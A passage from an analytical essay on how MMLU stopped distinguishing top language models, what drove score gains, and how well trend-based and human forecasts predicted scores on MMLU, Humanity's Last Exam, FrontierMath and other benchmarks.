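It is harder to say when MMLU stopped separating the best models. In DeepSeek's tests from late 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 88.3%, DeepSeek-V3 88.5% and Llama 3.1 405B 88.6%. These models came from three different companies, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores was smaller than the standard error of a difference, about 0.4 points. But o1, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem at length before answering, was about three points ahead of them. MMLU could still separate o1 from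 the ordinary chat models of the time, but it could no longer rank several of the best chat models.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define saturation in much the same way, taking the highest score so far as the ceiling. To measure how alike the top models are, the researchers use

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / SE
saturation index = e^(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. The index approaches 1 as the top five scores converge. The formula for SE uses the square root of the number of questions in place of the actual number, because otherwise very large tests would hardly ever count as saturated.

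The best of Li and colleagues' 2026 scores is 94.4% and the fifth-best is 90.7%. With a standard error (SE) of 3.4 points, R is 1.09 and the index is 0.31, at the bottom of the range that Akhtar and colleagues call moderate. If SE is calculated from all 14,042 questions, it falls to 0.3 points and the index is practically zero.

MMLU has enough questions to detect a difference of one point between two models. But changes in prompting can move a score by several points, and the answer key is unreliable for about 6.5% of the questions. By the end of 2024, differences between the best models were no larger than these effects, so that is the most reasonable date for saturation.

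### What replaced it

The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks co-founded, helped build a much harder successor called Humanity's Last Exam. It has 2,500 questions, and its makers rejected any question that existing models could answer. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the paper introducing it, cites scores above 90% on MMLU as the reason a new test was needed. GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the new exam and GPT-5 scored 25.3%.

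Laboratories have also moved their main comparisons to other benchmarks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares DeepSeek's flagship with rivals on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question and more emphasis on reasoning. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026), which describes a combined audio and text model, uses MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Redux. For models released in 2026, "From BERT to Frontier Agents" lists scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, instead of MMLU.

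MMLU-Pro may not last much longer. The six recent models in Li and colleagues' study scored between 84.5% and 93.8% on it.

The original MMLU is still useful for smaller models. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) uses it alongside MMLU-Redux. In Li and colleagues' comparison, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters scored between 58.4% and 72.0%, so the benchmark can still distinguish them.

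### What caused the rise

More computing power is the obvious explanation, but OpenAI didn't publish GPT-4's size or the computation and data used to train it. The company did show that it could predict GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, and it predicted the model's success on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth. Its report contains no such prediction for MMLU.

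Google's Gemini family shows the effect of scale more directly. With five examples, the 1.8-billion-parameter version scored 45.9%, the 3.25-billion version 55.8%, Gemini Pro 71.8% and Gemini Ultra 83.7%. But models of a given size also scored far higher in 2023 than in 2020. The smallest Gemini model beat GPT-3, which had 97 times as many parameters, though Google trained the small models to imitate larger ones and so needed a large model first.

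Meta's models show the same improvement, and imitation of that kind isn't the obvious explanation. On HELM, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 45.8% and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 66.8%. Meta trained Llama 3 on much more text, which also takes more computation, so the gain is evidence for the combined effect of data and computation. DeepSeek reports a similar gain in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Its base model has a third of the parameters of an earlier one but roughly matches it in knowledge, reasoning and coding, which the company attributes partly to better training data.

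Training after this first stage contributed less, at least until reasoning models appeared. Wei and Tay describe training PaLM on more than 1,800 tasks written as instructions, which took only 0.2% of the computation of its original training. PaLM's score rose from 70.7% to 75.4%, though some of the gain came from written reasoning and majority voting, which the earlier score didn't use. OpenAI found that training GPT-4 on human feedback barely changed its average on multiple-choice exams, which was 73.7% before and 74.0% after.

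Training models to reason had a clearer effect. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base model as DeepSeek-V3, and R1 scored 90.8%, compared with 88.5% for V3.

Practice on exam-style questions probably helped too, since the web contains a lot of material like MMLU's, but there is little direct evidence of how much it helped. Google's experiment with HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, shows how large such an effect can be. Gemini Ultra scored 87.8% at first and 96.0% after a hundred extra training steps on web pages matching HellaSwag's training questions, although the second score used one example in the prompt instead of ten. The effect on MMLU may not be as large, since its questions cover far more ground.

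Direct copying of test questions explains little of GPT-4's result. OpenAI checked 1,000 MMLU questions for 50-character passages that also appeared in the training data and estimated that about 0.6% were contaminated. Even if GPT-4 answered all of those from memory, they would account for only 0.6 points of its 16.4-point lead over GPT-3.5. The check would miss reworded copies, but OpenAI also tested GPT-4 on machine translations of the questions, where recognising the exact English wording would be of limited use. In 24 of the 26 languages, GPT-4 beat the best earlier English-language score. Contamination matters more above 90%, where a few hundred memorised answers could account for a model's whole lead.

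The MMLU paper doubted that scaling up existing models would be enough to solve the test. GPT-4's base model came close without written reasoning or training as an assistant, covering 95% of the distance from the guessing score to the estimated expert score. This is evidence against that doubt if scaling includes using more and better data. Whether making the 2020 models larger would have been enough remains untested, because developers changed the data and training methods at the same time.

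## What the episode shows about forecasting benchmark scores

Hypermind's forecasters predicted a record MMLU score for June 2023 that was almost 14 points too low. Extending a straight line through two published scores would have given a prediction about one point too low, though the line's accuracy depends partly on which two scores one picks.

### Extending the trend from March 2022

Steinhardt's trend ran from GPT-3's 43.9% in July 2020 to Chinchilla's 67.5% in March 2022, which is 1.18 points a month before rounding. Extending it by 15 months to June 2023 gives

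67.5 + 15 × 1.18 = 85.2%

A straight line eventually passes 100%, so an S-curve is more sensible. It rises slowly near the guessing score, fastest halfway up, and slowly again near the ceiling. With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100%, the standard S-curve becomes a straight line if one converts each score s to

z = ln((s − 25) / (100 − s))

Let z be the log-odds of a model's MMLU accuracy, rescaled so that chance (25%) is 0 and a perfect score is 1. Then z is −1.09 for GPT-3 and 0.27 for Chinchilla, a rise of 0.068 a month. At that rate, z would reach 1.29 after another 15 months, or 83.8% accuracy.

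GPT-4 scored 86.4% when it came out in March 2023, three months before the target date. For March, the straight-line and S-curve methods give 81.7% and 81.0%, both about five points too low. GPT-4's score was also above their forecasts for June, by 1.2 and 2.6 points.

Other choices would have looked just as reasonable in 2022:

| Method | Forecast for June 2023 |
|---|---|
| Line from GPT-3 (July 2020) to Chinchilla | 85.2% |
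| Same line, dating GPT-3's score to the MMLU paper (September 2020) | 87.2% |
| Line from UnifiedQA (September 2020) to Chinchilla | 83.0% |
| Line from GPT-3 to Gopher (December 2021) | 77.0% |
| Line from Gopher to Chinchilla | 105% |
| S-curve from GPT-3 to Chinchilla, ceiling 100% | 83.8% |
| Same S-curve, ceiling 95.8% (allowing for label errors) | 82.6% |
| Same S-curve, ceiling 89.8% (the expert estimate) | 80.6% |

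Nobody could have used the 95.8% ceiling in 2022, because the audit behind it came out in 2024. A line also fits any two points perfectly, so the fit can't be used to estimate how far off the line might be.

The near-perfect match with GPT-4 is therefore partly luck. But even the lowest figure in the table is above Hypermind's July 2022 median of 72.5%, so almost any reasonable extrapolation would have shown that the forecast was too low.

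The August 2021 forecasters' error is easier to excuse. The record score had barely risen since the MMLU paper, so they had almost no trend to extrapolate, and their median forecast of 57.1% already implied faster progress.

### Predicting scores from computing power

Models don't improve just because time passes, so forecasts can instead use the computation that went into training them. The research group Epoch AI tried this in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), using scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied language tasks. The scores came from 36 models in 11 families, whose training computation varied roughly 100,000-fold.

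The method first estimates each model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trained on. It then converts that loss into "scaled compute", the computation needed to reach it with the best split between model size and training text. By DeepMind's formula, Chinchilla's scaled compute is nearly four times Gopher's, although the two models took about the same computation to train.

Epoch AI fitted an S-curve to the models with lower scaled compute and used it to predict the scores of those with more. Across a tenfold increase in scaled compute, its predictions of average benchmark scores were off by an average of 6 percentage points, or about five months of progress at the 2020 to 2022 pace. A forecast with that much error would be accurate enough to rule out a score of 72.5% for June 2023, but not to show whether a model would pass the expert estimate.

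Errors grew the further the forecasts extrapolated, and forecasts based only on weak models were unreliable because scores can rise steeply after a slow start. Forecasters in 2020 would have had only weak models to use, since only one GPT-3 model scored above chance.

These tests used past data. The researchers fitted the curves without the scores to be predicted, but they could already see the general shape of the data when they chose an S-curve.

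Scores on individual tasks were harder to predict. Prediction errors were below 10% for more than half of the BIG-Bench tasks but much larger for some, especially multiple-choice tasks. Models can improve suddenly on one task, but these jumps happen at different scales for different tasks, so the average score rises more smoothly than the individual scores.

Averaging also cancels some of the errors. Suppose a forecaster typically misses by 15 points on each of MMLU's 57 subjects. If the errors were independent, the average would be off by only about 15/√57 = 2 points. In reality, a model that does better than expected in chemistry will probably do so in physics too. Even a correlation of 0.1 between the errors raises the figure to about 5 points. (The 15 points and the correlation are made up for illustration.)

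By the same logic, Barnett and Besiroglu's condition of more than 80% in every subject was harder to predict than an average.

### Forecasting the computation and the release date

A curve like Epoch AI's gives the expected score for a given amount of computation. Forecasting a score for June 2023 also requires predicting how much computation developers will use by then and when they will release the result.

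*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation used in large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that rate, it grows 3.2-fold in 15 months, compared with 5.7-fold if it doubles every six months.

Release dates also add uncertainty. OpenAI held GPT-4 for at least seven months before releasing it. At 1.18 points a month, that delay corresponds to about eight points, more than the average error in Epoch AI's tests.

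Developers have also largely stopped publishing how much computation they use. Pimpale and colleagues therefore compared it with a simpler input, the model's release date. They tested six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks, fitting each method to older models and predicting the best scores among newer ones. The errors below are root-mean-square errors, which give large misses extra weight:

| Method | From computation | From release date |
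|---|---|---|
| Predict the score directly | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| First predict general ability, measured by other benchmarks | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |
| First predict the model's rating from users' votes | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |

Release date predicted MMLU scores about as well as computation did, or better. One plausible reason is that release date also reflects improvements in training methods, which the computation figure doesn't capture. The evidence is thin, since few models were the best of their time and some test periods lasted only two months. Still, it suggests that extrapolating MMLU scores by release date would have been a reasonable way to forecast in 2022.

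### What makes a benchmark last

Hendrycks and colleagues expected MMLU to be "enduring" because it was broad and difficult. The 2026 saturation study by Akhtar and colleagues is the best available evidence on whether a benchmark's design affects how long it stays useful, though it doesn't directly test the effects of breadth or difficulty.

The researchers distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top models have similar scores well below the ceiling, so the scores of better models may spread out again. Their saturation index doesn't distinguish between the two. LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark, has an index of 0.99 because its top five models are within 1.1 points of each other, even though they score only about 79%.

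The sample consists of 60 text benchmarks. The researchers took most of them from major AI developers' reports between 2022 and 2025, requiring each to appear in at least five, and added others to cover particular designs. By their index, 29 of the 60 had high or very high saturation.

| Property | Association with saturation |
|---|---|
| Age | 42.9% of benchmarks under two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old; not statistically significant on its own |
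| More test questions | Less saturation |
| Questions written by experts | Less saturation at similar ages |
| Hidden test questions | No clear difference, but only eight benchmarks had them |
| Free-form answers instead of multiple choice | No clear difference |
| Several languages | Less saturation, but these benchmarks were 16 months younger on average |

The result for test size is partly built into the index, because a given gap between models counts as more meaningful when a test has more questions. A benchmark with 100 questions and an index of 0.90 would have an index of 0.35 if it had 10,000 questions and the same scores. Larger tests measure differences more precisely, but that isn't evidence that models take longer to master them.

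MMLU did well on test size and expert questions, but it still stopped separating the best models after about four years. The study's statistical model doesn't include breadth or initial difficulty. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that breadth helps and give BIG-Bench as an example, though they had excluded it from the sample for lack of data. They also name ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as a benchmark that had resisted saturation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later version.

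Nearly half of the benchmarks over five years old in this sample were not saturated. But the sample probably makes old benchmarks look more durable than they are, because it was unlikely to include any that developers had abandoned before 2022. The study also compares benchmarks at one point in time instead of following each until it saturates. The study therefore gives little support to the MMLU paper's argument that a hard, broad test would last, but doesn't refute that argument.

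### Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath

By January 2025, Hendrycks's group had become much less optimistic about how long a benchmark would last. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced a test on which models scored between 3.3% (GPT-4o) and 9.4% (DeepSeek-R1). The first version had 3,000 questions, and R1 answered only those without images. They noted how quickly earlier benchmarks had saturated and called it "plausible" that models would exceed 50% by the end of 2025.

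That turned out to be slightly too fast. In January 2026, the University of Sydney (2026) gave the top leaderboard score as 38.3%, from Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Developers reported higher scores, such as 44.4% for Grok 4 Heavy in July 2025. The first score above 50% listed in There's AI For That's *Humanity's Last Exam* is 54.0%, for Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. The remark wasn't exactly wrong, since "plausible" doesn't mean "likely", but as a central estimate it would have been about four months early.

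The launch scores were also low by design. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to stump existing models, and only about 13,000 questions went on to human review. A new model with different weaknesses could score higher without being more capable overall. Phan and colleagues warned that small changes in scores near zero mean little. The same applies to a trend line that starts from these scores.

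Scores rose much faster on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025 and 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In between, GPT-5 Pro scored 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*) and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*).

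Traders didn't expect this. At one point, traders in Manifold's play-money market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* put the chance of 90% or more by the end of 2026 at only 4%. They put the chance of a score between 60% and 80% at 57%.

The first and last Tier 4 scores come from different versions of the test. An audit found errors in 42% of the original FrontierMath problems, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), and the corrected version raised scores. The corrections can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems were faulty and no correct solution to them had received credit, a launch score of 5% would mean that the best model had solved about 9% of the sound problems.

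Leaked problems are another possible explanation, since OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld. One would expect the opposite if answers had leaked, so this result is reassuring about GPT-5.4 Pro, but it doesn't rule out leakage for later models.

A newer test, *FrontierMath Erdős*, restores the headroom by using unsolved problems. Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, and GPT-6 Astra resolved 3% of them. Scores on such a test are harder to forecast in one respect, because nobody knows how many of the conjectures any system could settle within the $300 allowed per problem, whereas MMLU's ceiling was somewhere in the nineties.

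### Forecasts for 2025

In a survey run by the website AI Digest, 421 people forecast the best scores on five benchmarks for the end of 2025. Epoch AI later reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Pimpale and colleagues had published trend-based forecasts for January 2026 on three of the same benchmarks, so one can compare people with a formula:

| Benchmark | Survey median | Trend forecast | Outcome |
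|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | None | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (problems older than Tier 4) | 40% | None | 40.7% |

The trend forecast for RE-Bench was so low partly because, unlike those for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, it didn't assume well-optimised tools and prompts. Pimpale and colleagues had also warned that their method did not account for the new reasoning models and might be too cautious.

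Human forecasters and the formula made similar mistakes on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. On Cybench, some respondents did not extend the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might make their models look dangerous.

Survey respondents clearly overpredicted scores on only one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. Some reasoned that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of the S-curve, as one might conclude from MMLU. Epoch AI's reviewer found their arguments broadly sound and was puzzled that scores hadn't come closer to 90%.

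AI Digest recruited its respondents mainly through X and its newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They weren't typical forecasters, which may be why they did better than the generalists who forecast MMLU.

### Slow forecasters or a selected example

One could conclude that forecasters systematically underestimate AI progress. The MMLU forecasts from the contests and the tournament of 2021 and 2022 were all too low. Steinhardt's forecast was a few points too low, and the later forecasts for Cybench, OSWorld and FrontierMath Tier 4 were also too low.

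But these cases are not a random sample. MMLU became famous partly because scores rose so quickly, and few people write about benchmarks on which scores rose slowly. The forecasts also overlap, because in July 2022 Steinhardt, Metaculus and Hypermind were all predicting the same June 2023 record. GPT-4 set that record, so the three errors are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

Selection is less of a problem when someone chooses the benchmarks before the results are known. Hypermind's 2021 contest did this, and its forecasts were too low for MMLU and MATH but too high for the image-classification test. In the 2025 survey, four of the five outcomes were above the median forecast, two of them only barely. If each outcome were equally likely to fall on either side, at least four would be above the median forecast 19% of the time. Results on the five benchmarks also depend on many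 of the same models, which makes the evidence weaker.

The forecasts from 2021 and 2022 are good evidence that forecasters then, especially generalists, underestimated language models, but weaker evidence of a permanent bias that one could correct for. Hypermind's first MMLU forecast was about ten points too low. Adding ten points to each of the 2025 survey's four percentage forecasts would have made them more accurate for Cybench and OSWorld but less accurate for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, and would have reduced the average error only from 10.1 points to 9.8.
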